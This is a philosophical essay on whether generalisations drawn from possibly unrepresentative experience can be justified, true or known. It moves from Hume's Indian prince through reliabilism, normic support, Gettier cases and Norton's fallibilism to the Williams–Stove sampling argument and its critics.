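# Justified and true beliefs about general regularities when past experience may be unrepresentative

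## Reasoning well and still being wrong

A general belief is a belief about every case of some kind, such as the belief that fresh milk sours in a warm kitchen or that the rivers of a country never freeze. People can rarely observe every case, so they extend what they found in some cases to the rest, which philosophers call induction. Even careful induction can fail, because the unobserved cases may differ from the observed ones. Philosophers have mostly asked what justifies induction at all. Statisticians have developed ways of choosing cases that make it safer, and engineers face the same problem when they train a machine-learning model on one set of examples and then use it on others.

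David Hume gave two examples of careful reasoning that can lead to error in section X of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he discusses whether anyone should believe reports of miracles. Someone in Britain who expects better weather in any week of June than in a week of December "would reason justly, and conformably to experience", Hume wrote, but may still be mistaken. He thought that an Indian prince who had never known a cold climate also "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost.

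The two mistakes are of different kinds. Hume called conclusions from mixed experience "probability" and conclusions from long experience without an exception "proof", although Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, thinks Hume saw the boundary as less sharp than it first looks. The weather-watcher has mixed experience. Anyone who has lived through a few British summers has seen weeks of bad weather in June, and could count them to estimate how often the forecast will fail. This is why Hume says that such a person has no cause to complain of experience when the rain comes. The prince had seen no exceptions, because all the variation that would have undermined his belief lay outside his experience. If he followed Hume's rule that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", he had reason to be more confident than the weather-watcher.

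Hume almost certainly took the prince from John Locke. Some sixty years earlier, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, Locke told of a Dutch ambassador who entertained the King of Siam with stories about Holland. He said that in cold weather the water there sometimes became so hard that people walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the earlier strange stories because he took the ambassador for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie". Locke held that belief short of certainty rests on a person's own experience and the testimony of others, and the story illustrates what happens when the two conflict.

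In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman finds an even earlier example of the same pattern. Thomas More imagined a man of India who had never left his country or met a white person, and who might suppose that whiteness was against human nature. Joseph Butler also used the example of the prince, after Locke and before Hume. According to Hobart's analysis of Butler's argument (hosted by the online library CCEL), limited observation warrants "a fair conclusion in the way of analogy, though a false one".

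### What the prince was entitled to conclude

The Indian prince was an awkward example for Hume, who wanted to show that uniform experience of nature outweighs testimony for a miracle. *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998) recounts how his early critics replied that miracles are no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's. Millican sees a related danger that the argument would rule out accepting testimony for any surprising new phenomenon, and so make scientific advance impossible. Hume added the prince only in the 1750 edition, according to Earman, and then wrote a further note about him, which reached the printer too late to go in its proper place and was put on the last page.

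In that note Hume says that the inhabitants of Sumatra, who have always seen water fluid in their own climate, ought to regard the freezing of their own rivers as a prodigy. But they have never seen water in Muscovy (Russia) in winter, and therefore they "cannot reasonably be positive what would there be the consequence". A Russian winter puts nature in a situation unknown to them, and Hume compares this to a new experiment, whose outcome is always uncertain. Analogy would not have helped them, because water stays entirely liquid down to the freezing point and then turns hard. A person who had watched hot water become tepid would have seen no trend towards ice.

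The Sumatrans' observations give good support to the belief that their rivers do not freeze, which is about cases much like those they have seen, but poor support to the belief that water never freezes anywhere, which also covers temperatures they have never experienced. Read with the note, Hume's praise of the prince is narrower than it first sounds. The prince could justly withhold belief and ask for very strong testimony. Being certain that a report is false is a stronger response, and on this reading the King of Siam went too far when he declared himself sure.

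In response to the note, Earman argues that if the prince's error is to move from one range of temperatures to another, Hume must explain why the same complaint does not undermine all induction. Every inductive inference, he says, moves from an observed range of times, places or temperatures to an unobserved one. Hume's qualification that experience applies to cases "where all the circumstances are the same" does not settle the matter, because circumstances are probably never exactly the same twice, and nobody can list in advance which of them are relevant. Pooling the experience of all humanity would not fully solve the problem either, because if our species arose in the heat of Africa, there was a time when everyone alive was in the prince's position.

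Earman accepts that requiring observations from varied circumstances, or a representative sample, would help. But he thinks the problem will recur as long as the rule of induction turns a finite run of uniform cases into certainty about all cases. Particle physicists do not reason this way. They have observed vast numbers of protons without verifying a single decay, yet they still spend time and money on experiments to detect one.

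This objection weakens the claim to certainty more than it weakens the distinction in Hume's note. A Sumatran who is certain of nothing can still have a much better case for ice-free rivers at home than for ice-free rivers in Russia. But Earman is right that the observations alone do not determine which places the better case covers. That requires judging that temperature affects freezing and that, say, the day of the week does not, and the prince had seen nothing that would have taught him this. His example leaves open which unseen cases a person's experience justifies beliefs about, and how that person could discover the limits.

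### Terms

The *domain* of a general belief, which statisticians call the population, is all the cases the belief is about, seen and unseen. The *sample* is the cases the reasoner has observed. For the belief that water never freezes, the domain is all water in every climate and season, and the prince's sample was the water he had happened to come across. In a *representative sample*, a property occurs about as often as it does in the whole domain. A sample can therefore be representative for one property but not for another. The prince could learn from his sample that water quenches thirst, but not whether it freezes.

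*Random sampling* is a way of choosing cases that gives every case in the domain a known, usually equal, chance of selection. The method doesn't guarantee a representative sample, but a badly unrepresentative one is unlikely unless the sample is very small. Suppose that 30 per cent of the world's rivers freeze each winter. Someone who picks twenty at random from the whole world will find all twenty free of ice less than once in a thousand tries, since 0.7²⁰ is about 0.0008. If they pick at random only from Sumatra, every river will be free of ice, even if they pick two hundred.

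To *believe* something is to take it to be so, with more or less confidence, and the belief is *true* if things are that way. A single exception makes a belief about all cases false, but a belief about most cases can be true despite many exceptions. A belief is *justified* if the reasoner is right to hold it given what they have to go on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* describes this kind of justification, roughly, as whatever gives a belief more rational support, where the support aims at truth. Philosophers disagree about whether this support consists in a person's evidence or in the reliability of the way they formed the belief, and some doubt that a false generalisation can be justified at all.

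On the traditional analysis, *knowledge* is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two cases that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemology*, many philosophers take to refute that analysis decisively. A belief can be both justified and true even when its justification has little to do with its truth. This can happen with generalisations too. Suppose a grocer hands a customer three apples that he has picked out for their sweetness, and the customer concludes that the whole crate is sweet. The whole crate is in fact sweet, but the three apples would have tasted the same if all the others had been sour, so it seems wrong to say that the customer knows the crate is sweet.

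*Fallibilism* is the view that a belief can be justified by evidence that does not guarantee its truth. Strictly, the term, which comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, names the claim that no justification is conclusive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people who accept this claim also hold that inconclusive justification is still justification. They do not claim that all beliefs are false or that people should always feel doubtful. Locke similarly wrote that in matters of probability we cannot always be sure that no evidence "yet unseen" would outweigh what we have, and that we have to decide anyway to conduct our lives.

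A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens a justification. It need not be a counterexample. If a traveller had convinced the prince that Holland is far colder than anywhere the prince had visited, this would have weakened the prince's justification for not believing in ice, even if the traveller had not shown him any.

Justification and truth can each be present without the other, which makes four combinations.

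| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | "Fresh milk sours in a warm kitchen", from someone who has left milk out many times, in several kitchens | "The dogs around here are all friendly", from a newcomer who has met thirty of them in the park and does not know that the owners of the fierce ones keep them at home |
| **Unjustified** | "It rains a lot in Bergen", from a tourist who spent one wet afternoon there | "People who drive red cars are all reckless", from a driver whom two red cars cut off last week |

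The newcomer with the dogs is in the prince's position. If every dog in the area had been friendly, she would have met the same thirty dogs and formed the same belief on the same grounds, so she can't tell from her experience whether her belief is true. John D. Norton calls this the opacity of truth in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025). He says it is easy to miss in philosophers' examples because an all-knowing narrator states which beliefs are true, and real inquirers have no narrator. He proposes dropping truth from the definition of knowledge and requiring only strong support from experience. This fits the way people talk about scientific knowledge, some of which later turns out to be wrong, but it oddly implies that a person can know something false. If we keep justification and truth separate, we can say that the newcomer's belief was justified but false.

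### Hume's circle

Hume also raised a doubt about induction that applies to every sample, however anyone chose it. He set it out in section IV of the *Enquiry*, with bread as his example. The bread he had eaten in the past had nourished him, and he wanted to know what reasoning leads from there to the belief that other bread will do so too. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The inference from past bread to the next loaf assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle.
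2. An argument for the assumption must proceed either by pure reasoning, without help from observation, or from experience.
3. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature changes. Anyone can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire.
4. Experience cannot establish it either. The most that experience shows is that unobserved cases have resembled observed ones up to now, and to conclude that they will go on doing so is to use the assumption again.
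5. So every argument for the assumption either fails or goes in a circle.

Philosophers still disagree about how much follows from this. Most readers have taken Hume to conclude that no inductive belief is justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Garrett and David Owen think he was making a psychological claim about which mental process produces these beliefs. Hume thought custom produces them. After seeing flame and heat together many times, people cannot help expecting heat from the next flame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that Bertrand Russell later separated the cause of such expectations from their justification. Repetition causes people and animals to form expectations, but that does not settle whether they have any reasonable ground for giving those expectations weight.

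The argument shows at least that inductive beliefs are fallible. The sceptical conclusion also requires the premise that evidence gives no support to a belief unless it guarantees that the belief is true. Most epistemologists reject this premise, though they have not agreed on a reply to the sceptic. Some philosophers try to prove only that an inductive conclusion is probable, for instance by counting how many of the possible samples resemble the whole population.

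Hume's general doubt about induction does not help anyone tell a good sample from a bad one, because it applies equally to twenty rivers chosen at random from the whole world and to twenty in Sumatra, and to beliefs about next year's rivers in either place. The narrower doubt is whether, assuming induction often works, this particular experience is a poor guide to this particular domain. It needs a specific ground, such as a condition that affects the property and hardly varied in anything the reasoner saw. More experience can sometimes settle this narrower doubt, but it cannot settle the general one.

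Hume held both views. In a note to section IX, on why some people reason better than others, he calls the forming of general maxims from particular observations "a very nice operation", meaning a delicate one, and says that people commonly get it wrong through haste or "a narrowness of mind, which sees not on all sides". He also observes that books and conversation enlarge one person's experience more than another's. The prince could have asked the travellers how cold their winters were and compared the answer with the coldest night he could remember. He might then have found that his own experience did not cover the case they were arguing about, even if he still doubted them about the ice.

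## Whether a false generalisation can be justified

Hume praised the Indian prince's reasoning but gave no general account of what makes a belief justified. Philosophers have since proposed several accounts, which disagree about cases like the prince's. To compare them, imagine a woman who has lived on a hot island for sixty years. She has seen water in wells, ponds, jars and the sea, by day and by night and in every season, and it has always been liquid. Nobody has told her about ice or about much colder places. She believes that water never freezes on the island, which is true, and that it never freezes anywhere, which is false. Is she justified in holding the false belief?

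### Evidence and probability

*Explanationist Evidentialism and Awareness* defines evidentialism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the person's evidence. Evidence can support a false belief, so the islander's belief could be justified even though it is false. Some evidentialists add that evidence supports whatever best explains it. "Water is always liquid" would explain everything she has seen, but so would "water is liquid when it is warm". Evidentialists have to decide whether the second explanation weakens the support for her belief even though she has never thought of it.

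Many philosophers measure support by probability. Backes (2019), in *What Justifies Belief?*, uses "the Lockean View" for the claim that a belief is justified if and only if it is highly probable for the person who holds it. The probability of the islander's belief that water is always liquid is relative to her evidence, so frozen rivers in Russia do not lower it as long as she knows nothing about them. But "always liquid" and "liquid when warm" both predict that all the water on a hot island will be liquid. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, her observations therefore leave the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. If "always liquid" deserved nine times the confidence of "liquid when warm" before she had seen any water, it still does after sixty years, and its probability is at most 0.9. Whether that justifies her belief depends on how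 probable a belief must be to count as highly probable, and on whether the starting ratio was reasonable.

General beliefs raise another problem for this account. Suppose that each of a thousand rivers has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying liquid this year, independently of the others. On this account, someone could be justified in believing of each river that it will not freeze. But the chance that none of them freezes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so they could not be justified in believing that no river will freeze. Backes counts this against the Lockean View, because it seems that anyone justified in believing several things should be justified in believing them together. The problem is less serious for the islander, since rivers in one climate tend to freeze or stay liquid together, than for generalisations whose exceptions occur independently.

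The best-known objection comes from lotteries. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million has a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing, but most people would deny that she knows before the draw that she will lose. Yet they claim to know many less probable things by induction. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, sharpens the puzzle with a factory that produces exactly one defective widget in every thousand. One inspector stamps each widget "OK" without looking and is right 999 times in a thousand. A colleague tests each widget carefully with a detector and gets three in a thousand wrong. When they disagree, the lazy inspector is right about three times in four. But only the colleague can know that a particular widget is sound. Adler's explanation is that the lazy method guarantees one error in every batch, whereas the colleague can get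 a whole batch right, and her occasional mistakes come from interference with a method that suits its purpose.

Defenders of the probability account can accept that the ticket-holder's belief is justified and say it lacks something else that knowledge needs. This keeps the account intact, but they still have to explain why the ticket-holder ought to say "I'll almost certainly lose" and not simply "I'll lose". Adler thinks ordinary induction allows outright belief because people who reason this way take normal conditions for granted. Someone who believes that Jim will be in Tallahassee on Monday has already assumed that Jim will not have a heart attack on the way, and usually has background reasons for assuming so. The islander also takes normal conditions for granted when she forms her belief about the next jar of water, and on the island they hold. When she forms her belief about all water,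 she also assumes that conditions elsewhere are like those at home, and she has no evidence about that.

### Reliable ways of forming beliefs

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by how the person arrived at it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposes that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Reasoning cannot be expected to produce truths from false premises, so he judges it by how often its conclusions are true when its premises are. He does not require a process to be perfectly reliable, and concludes that some justified beliefs are false. He also holds that a belief based on random sampling, or on very varied instances, is more justified than one based on a narrow sector of the population, because it is less likely to be mistaken. On this view, the islander's belief is less justified than one based on a varied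 sample would be, because all of the islander's water came from a narrow sector.

How badly this counts against her depends on which cases we use to measure reliability. Her premises are true, and if we count only the predictions she makes at home, about the next jar or the next night, her way of reasoning almost never fails. If we count the same sort of prediction in all climates, it fails wherever there are hard winters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, in situations linked to the one in question, from global reliability, across all or many uses of a process. Local reliability is enough to justify her belief about the island's water, but it much less clearly justifies her belief about all water, because that belief is mostly about places that the local count leaves out.

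Adler describes a mistake of this kind that most people share. Psychologists have found that our intuitive sense of how things move is closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's, and in some ways closer to Newton's than to Einstein's. Nothing that happens at the slow speeds and in the weak gravity of ordinary life would prove this intuition wrong. Our judgements about moving objects are therefore mostly true, even though we understand motion poorly. Adler takes this to show that we want more from good reasoning than a high proportion of true beliefs.

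The choice of cases is one form of the *generality problem*. Any belief results from a process that fits many descriptions, and each description covers a different set of cases with a different success rate. The islander's process could be described as generalising from experience, from long and uniform experience, or from warm water to all water. Goldman himself saw that a description can be so narrow that it fits only one belief, which makes the process either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. If we described processes that narrowly, every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified.

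One reply, which Adler takes from James Beebe, is to keep narrowing the description until no further division makes a statistical difference. The description then leaves out the day of the week, because people generalise about as well on Wednesdays as on Thursdays. It includes temperature, because conclusions about freezing drawn in warm places are less reliable in cold ones. By this test the islander's belief about all water is clearly unjustified, but the test relies on a fact about temperature that she had no way of learning. Goldman could accept that, since he denies that people can always tell whether their own beliefs are justified.

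Stewart (2026), in *Conditional reliability and induction*, raises a wider problem for reliabilism. Nelson Goodman showed that any set of observations fits many incompatible generalisations, and one can use this to argue that inductive inferences from true premises mostly lead to false conclusions. Reliabilism would then imply that no inductive belief is justified. To avoid this result, Stewart takes into account which inferences a person is disposed to make.

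James Van Cleve used reliabilism in 1984 to answer Hume's charge that every defence of induction is circular. He argued that if induction is reliable, people can be justified in using it without first proving that it is, and can then learn from its past successes that it works. The islander could likewise conclude that generalising from her surroundings is reliable, because nearly all her generalisations about them have held up. But those successes all come from the same island, so they are little evidence of whether her generalisations hold elsewhere.

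Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen objected in 1983 that a belief can be justified even if the process behind it is unreliable. They imagined a person whose experiences are like ours but come from a deceiving demon. The victim's beliefs about the world are nearly all false, so the processes behind them are unreliable, but the victim seems as justified as we are. This is the *new evil demon problem*. A less fanciful case compares the islander with a woman who has had exactly the same sixty years of experience but lives on a planet that is warm everywhere. Both reason in the same way, but only the second woman's belief is true. It is hard to see how the weather in places neither has heard of could make one more reasonable than the other.

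Goldman had already considered the opposite case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. He suggested that reliabilists could count only environments that nobody manipulates, or could measure a process by its reliability in our own world, wherever the believer lives. In 1986 he instead measured reliability in "normal worlds", the possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Juan Comesaña later treated "justified" as partly indexical, like the word "here". It can refer to reliability in the speaker's world or in the believer's, so the demon's victim is justified in one sense and unjustified in the other.

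These replies help the islander less than they help the demon's victim. Nobody has manipulated her surroundings, and she lives in our world, which has winters. The appeal to normal worlds helps her if her neighbours' general beliefs define those worlds, but not if ours do. Her neighbours believe that the whole world is warm, and in such a world her reasoning would be reliable. A reliabilist who extended the indexical reply from worlds to regions could say that her belief is justified relative to the island but not relative to the whole planet. That describes her situation accurately but gives no single answer to whether she is justified.

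### Whether an error would need explaining

Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), rejects the idea that justification is a matter of keeping the risk of error low. He imagines that his computer picks a random number each time he turns it on, and that one number in a million gives a red background while the rest give a blue one. He turns it on and leaves the room without looking at the screen. Bruce, who knows nothing about the arrangement, comes in and sees a blue screen. Smith's evidence makes it more probable that the screen is blue than Bruce's does, because Bruce could be hallucinating or a coloured light could be shining on the screen. But Bruce can simply believe that it is blue, while Smith ought to go and look. If Bruce were wrong, something would have to explain his error, whereas an error by Smith might need no explanation, because the computer has to pick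 some number and the one that gives red is no stranger than any other.

Smith says evidence gives a belief *normic support* if it would be less normal for the evidence to be true and the belief false than for both to be true. He thinks a belief needs normic support to be justified. "More normal" here means that a situation needs less explanation, not that it happens more often. Even if roadworks delay Tim every day, it can still be true that he would normally be home by six.

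The islander's belief about her own water easily passes this test, because something very odd would have to happen for a jar in her kitchen to freeze tonight. Her belief about all water seems to fail it. She could have had exactly the same experience in a world with cold countries, without anything going wrong with her eyes, her memory or the island, because people in hot places ordinarily see only liquid water.

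The test is less decisive than this suggests. Someone could defend the islander by comparing cold to Tim's roadworks. On that view, water is normally liquid and cold explains the exceptions, however common they are. Smith deliberately leaves open what normality is, so his account doesn't settle the case until we decide which conditions are normal for water, and the islander would presumably choose warm ones.

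Backes objects that accounts like Smith's are too demanding. Suppose, for example, that a geographer picks 2,000 rivers at random worldwide and finds that none freezes. If one river in a hundred did freeze, a sample like this would turn up less than once in 500 million tries. But it could turn up by pure chance, with nothing to explain it, so it gives no normic support to the belief that fewer than one river in a hundred freezes. It seems strange that such a careful survey should provide less justification than Bruce's glance at a screen.

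Smith's discussion of a similar case suggests how he would reply. If a woman won a hundred-ticket lottery fifty years running, people would insist that there must be an explanation. Yet the odds are the same as those of winning once in a lottery with 10¹⁰⁰ tickets, and Smith attributes our different reactions to a bias against patterned outcomes. The geographer, then, should believe only that it is overwhelmingly probable that few rivers freeze. Most statisticians could accept this, since they usually attach a probability to their conclusions. *Normalcy, Understanding and the Problem of Statistical Evidence* (2019) argues that an account based on explanation handles statistical evidence better than Smith's does, even by his own standards.

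In other cases Smith's account is easier to satisfy than the probability account. He imagines inviting fifty guests to dinner. All of them accept, and each is 90 per cent likely to come, so the chance that all fifty come is about one in two hundred. But if any guest stayed away there would be some explanation, such as a cold or a car accident, so the host's evidence gives normic support to the belief that everyone will come. Smith considers adding a minimum probability, which would make this belief unjustified. He also takes seriously the more radical answer that the host is justified, because it would be odd to accept of each guest in turn that they will come and then refuse to say that they all will.

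### Excused rather than justified

Other philosophers deny that a false belief can ever be justified. Timothy Williamson and Jonathan Sutton hold that only knowledge is fully justified belief, and Clayton Littlejohn holds that a justified belief must at least be true. On their view, the islander has an excuse for her false belief but no justification. She resembles a cook who relies on a wrongly printed label and serves nuts to a friend, who becomes ill. The cook should not have served the food, but nobody would blame him. The knowledge requirement also deals neatly with lotteries. The ticket-holder does not know that she will lose, so she is not justified in believing it, however good the odds.

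The usual complaint is that this makes justification depend too much on facts outside the person's view. Littlejohn (2020) calls this the "too externalist" objection in *Justification knowledge and normality*. Opponents add that excuses cover too many different people. Someone under hypnosis may also have an excuse for a false belief, and calling both that person and the islander excused hides the fact that she reasoned well from sixty years of careful observation.

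Williamson can answer that excuses differ in quality. A person with a settled habit of believing only what she knows might have believed the same thing in the islander's position, whereas the hypnotised person's belief does not come from any such habit. Opponents reply that this better kind of excuse is what they meant by justification, so the two sides are partly arguing about a word. But a person with that habit might have believed only that water on the island never freezes, in which case the islander's excuse for generalising further would be weaker by Williamson's test.

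The view has the awkward consequence that physicists in 1850 were not justified in believing Newton's laws without restriction, because the laws are not exactly true at very high speeds. Yet those physicists had some of the best evidence anyone had ever collected. Defenders of the view can say that the physicists were justified in a more modest belief, that the laws hold very closely at the speeds they had studied, which parallels the islander's belief about her own water. But the physicists had little reason to think the laws might fail at higher speeds, and would have said they believed the laws themselves.

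McGlynn (2012) discusses views that keep knowledge as the standard for justification but allow for bad luck in *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*. According to Smith, Alexander Bird's version is that a belief is justified if, in some possible world, someone in the same mental state forms a corresponding belief that is knowledge. The islander's counterpart on the planet that is warm everywhere may well know that water never freezes there. If she does, the islander's belief is justified on Bird's view, even though it is false.

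Most of these accounts allow that a false generalisation can be justified, but they differ more on whether the islander's is. Nearly all of them count her belief about her own water as justified, but each has difficulty with her extending it to places unlike any she has seen. The case for calling her justified is strongest if we judge her only by what she could have thought of, and weaker if we expect her to notice that all her water was warm.

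### True by luck

The customer who tasted the grocer's three apples had a justified belief that was true by luck. Norton's *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) recounts one of Gettier's own cases, along with many later variants. A man has good evidence that his rival Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. In fact he gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too.

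Something similar could happen to the islander. Suppose there is a mountain inland that she has never heard of. It is cold enough at the top to freeze water, but the only water there is a pond that a hot spring keeps warm. Her belief that the island's water never freezes is justified by everything she has seen in the lowlands, and it is true, but only because of the spring. If the spring had dried up and the pond had frozen, she would have had the same experience and formed the same belief. Most philosophers would say that she does not know that the island's water never freezes.

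Philosophers have tried to define knowledge by adding a further condition to justified true belief. Duncan Pritchard's *safety* condition is that in most nearby possible worlds the person holds the belief only if it is true. If the spring could easily have dried up, the islander's belief is unsafe. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that Gettier cases will remain possible as long as a justified belief can be false, because one can take any justified false belief and change the story so that an accident makes it true. Anyone who accepts that a false generalisation can be justified should therefore expect some justified generalisations to be true only by luck. Those who say that only knowledge is justified deny that either kind of generalisation is justified.

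Norton thinks that cases like these are common in science. *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* gives the example of Edwin Hubble, who reported in 1929 that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distance. Hubble estimated the distances using stars called Cepheids, whose brightness varies regularly. He did not know that there is more than one type of Cepheid and assumed the wrong type for nearby galaxies, which made all his other distances wrong too. Later astronomers found only one other type that mattered, and correcting for it multiplied every distance by the same factor.

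That is why his law survived. If speed v equals H times the estimated distance d, and the true distance is D = kd for every galaxy, then v = (H/k)D, so speed is still proportional to distance. Only the constant changes, and it fell from about 500 to about 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years).

Hubble was luckier than he could have known, because an error that varied from galaxy to galaxy could have distorted the law itself. But his case is less like the islander's pond than Norton's comparison suggests. The proportional relationship depends only on the galaxies' relative distances, which his method got roughly right. The evidence that supported his law was therefore connected to what made it true, whereas nothing in the islander's evidence was connected to the hot spring.

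### Whether scientific knowledge has to be true

Norton's proposal to drop truth from the definition of knowledge rests on the fallibility of induction. In *Applications of small-e empiricism* (2026) he distinguishes two kinds of fallibilism. Epistemologists usually mean that people are fallible in what they can know, and some include errors from poor memory, unreliable senses or bad reasoning. Norton means that inductive support itself is fallible, because it leaves some chance of error however well a person reasons.

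This need not make anyone a sceptic. Norton notes that a 20-year-old American man will live another 20,319 days on average. If he concludes each morning that this day will not be his last, he will be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Norton compares scientific conclusions to bets of this kind, a few of which are bound to fail. The islander, by contrast, would be wrong about one river after another if she relied on her belief during a Russian winter, because the same gap in her experience affects every prediction. Her predictions have rarely failed on the island, but we can infer very little from that about how often they would fail in Russia.

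Norton argues against requiring truth in a definition of scientific knowledge. He thinks the definition should let us point to particular results of our best science and say that we know them. If it required truth, he argues, we could never do this, because we cannot check whether a result is true separately from its support. In *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* he pictures a "Library of Truth" that contains every truth about the world of which we are certain, and it is empty. If strong support is enough for knowledge, Gettier cases are no longer a problem either, because a well-supported belief that turns out true by luck is a better outcome than one that turns out false.

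Most philosophers still think that nobody can know something false, and they have a good reply to Norton. A definition of knowledge can require truth without requiring anyone to be certain that the requirement is met. Strong evidence that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains is equally strong evidence that this claim is true. Someone who may assert the claim on fallible evidence may also assert that it is true, and can then say, fallibly, that people know it. Norton seems to demand certainty before we may call something knowledge, but not before we may assert it. Goldman's remark that a person can know something without knowing that he knows it also supports the reply.

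Requiring knowledge to be true also lets us describe corrections properly. Suppose a visitor from Moscow shows the islander a photograph of people skating on a river. She would naturally say she had thought she knew that water never freezes, but had been wrong. If strong support is enough for knowledge, and her support was strong, she would have to say that she used to know it. The visitor would have known at the same time that water does freeze, so they would have known contradictory things. Norton could reply that all that matters is that she had good reason to believe it. That is a reason to talk about justification when we judge her reasoning, but not to call her mistaken belief knowledge.

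Replacing truth with strong support has a further problem. Norton says that we can find out whether a belief has strong support, but on his own theory of induction, the strength of that support depends on background facts about the domain. The islander's observations support a belief about all water only if temperature does not affect whether water is liquid, and she cannot check this on the island. She can therefore be wrong about how well supported her belief is for the same reason she is wrong about whether it is true.

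## The argument that most samples resemble the whole

If Norton is right, how well the islander's observations support her belief depends on facts about water that she cannot check. The American philosopher Donald Cary Williams thought arithmetic alone could show that a large sample supports a conclusion about its domain, whatever the domain is like. He set out the argument in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and the Australian philosopher David Stove revised and defended it in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). Few philosophers have accepted it, but the objections to it show what a sample needs besides size.

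Williams and Stove saw a gap in Hume's argument that any justification of induction is circular. Because we can conceive of nature changing, we cannot prove that unobserved cases certainly resemble observed ones. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* points out that pure reasoning could still prove that they probably do. Such a proof would not be circular, because it would not rely on experience.

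### From most samples to this one

The argument uses a pattern of reasoning called the *statistical syllogism*. For example, if all we know is that a barrel holds 100 balls, 99 of them red, and that someone is about to take one out, we should be 99 per cent confident that the ball will be red. In general, if a proportion r of the Fs are G, and a is an F, then the probability that a is G is r. When r is 1, this becomes an ordinary syllogism: all Fs are G, a is an F, so a is G. Williams thought that the cases where r is between 0 and 1 were matters of logic too.

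So far the inference goes only from a barrel to a ball, whereas induction goes from a sample to a domain. Williams imagined another barrel that contains samples instead of balls. Suppose that a domain consists of 95 white balls and 5 black ones. Someone could take about 17 trillion different sets of ten from it. Say that a set *matches* the domain if its proportion of white balls is within five percentage points of the domain's. A set of ten then matches if it includes no more than one black ball, and 92 per cent of the sets do. 97 per cent of the sets of thirty match, and so do all the sets of fifty, because a mismatch in a set of fifty would take six black balls and there are only five.

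In a large domain the same thing happens whatever the proportion of white balls, provided that the sample is large enough. For ravens, the argument goes like this:

1. Of all the possible samples of a certain large size, the great majority match the domain.
2. This is a sample of that size.
3. So, by the statistical syllogism, this sample probably matches the domain.
4. In this sample, 95 per cent of the ravens are black.
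5. So probably about 95 per cent of all ravens are black.

The last step relies on matching being symmetric. If the sample's proportion is within three points of the domain's, then the domain's is within three points of the sample's. The first premise is a theorem, and we can check the second and fourth by looking at the sample. None of them refers to the uniformity of nature.

### How large a sample has to be

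*Chebyshev's inequality* gives a safe answer. It concerns any quantity that varies from case to case, and it puts a limit on the share of cases that lie at least a distance d from the average. That share is never more than the variance (the average squared distance from the average) divided by d². Here the cases are all the possible samples of size n, and the quantity is the proportion of black ravens in each. Its average is p, the proportion in the whole domain, and its variance is at most p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when exactly half of all ravens are black, and then it comes to 0.25/n. So the share of samples that are off by 0.01 or more is at most

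0.25 / (n × 0.0001) = 2,500 / n.

For n = 250,000, the sample size *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* uses, that is 1 per cent, so at least 99 per cent of samples of that size are within one percentage point of the truth.

Chebyshev's inequality covers every shape of distribution, so its bound is far too loose for this one. The normal approximation gives much better figures because the proportions in large samples closely follow a bell curve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Cary Williams* (2013), Stove used a sample of 3,020 ravens and counted it as a match if its proportion was within three percentage points of the domain's. The table gives the share of samples that match in the worst case, when half the domain has the property.

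| Sample size | A match is within | Chebyshev: at least | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 points | 72% | 94% |
| 3,020 | 3 points | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 75% | 95% |
| 250,000 | 1 point | 99% | over 99.999% |

The formula does not include the size of the domain, so a sample of 3,020 is as good for a billion ravens as for a hundred thousand. A reasoner can choose the sample size without knowing how many ravens there are or how many are black. So having seen only a tiny fraction of the domain is no objection to generalising about it.

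### Whether the sample has to be random

Critics have mostly attacked the third step. Alice Ambrose and Frederick Will did so in 1948 responses to Williams, and M. B. Brown and Marcus Giaquinto in 1987 reviews of Stove's book. They argued that even if most possible samples match the domain, most of the samples people actually collect might not. To rule this out, we would need to know that the sampling was fair, meaning that every possible sample was equally likely to be drawn. Brown added that we could learn this only by induction, which would bring back Hume's circle.

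Giaquinto imagined that a high proportion of ravens are not black, but that these ravens live in very remote places, are hard to spot, and look like birds of another species. Most large sets of ravens would still resemble the whole population, but any set birdwatchers were likely to put together would contain too many black ones.

Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, also argued that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption about randomness. In one of his examples, a sealed room contains a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes you a ball through a slot, you look at it and hand it back, and this happens 3,000 times. The ball is black 95 per cent of the time. Indurkhya thought any rational person would be very reluctant to conclude that about 95 per cent of the balls in the room are black, because for all you know, the person inside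 has been using the same two balls throughout.

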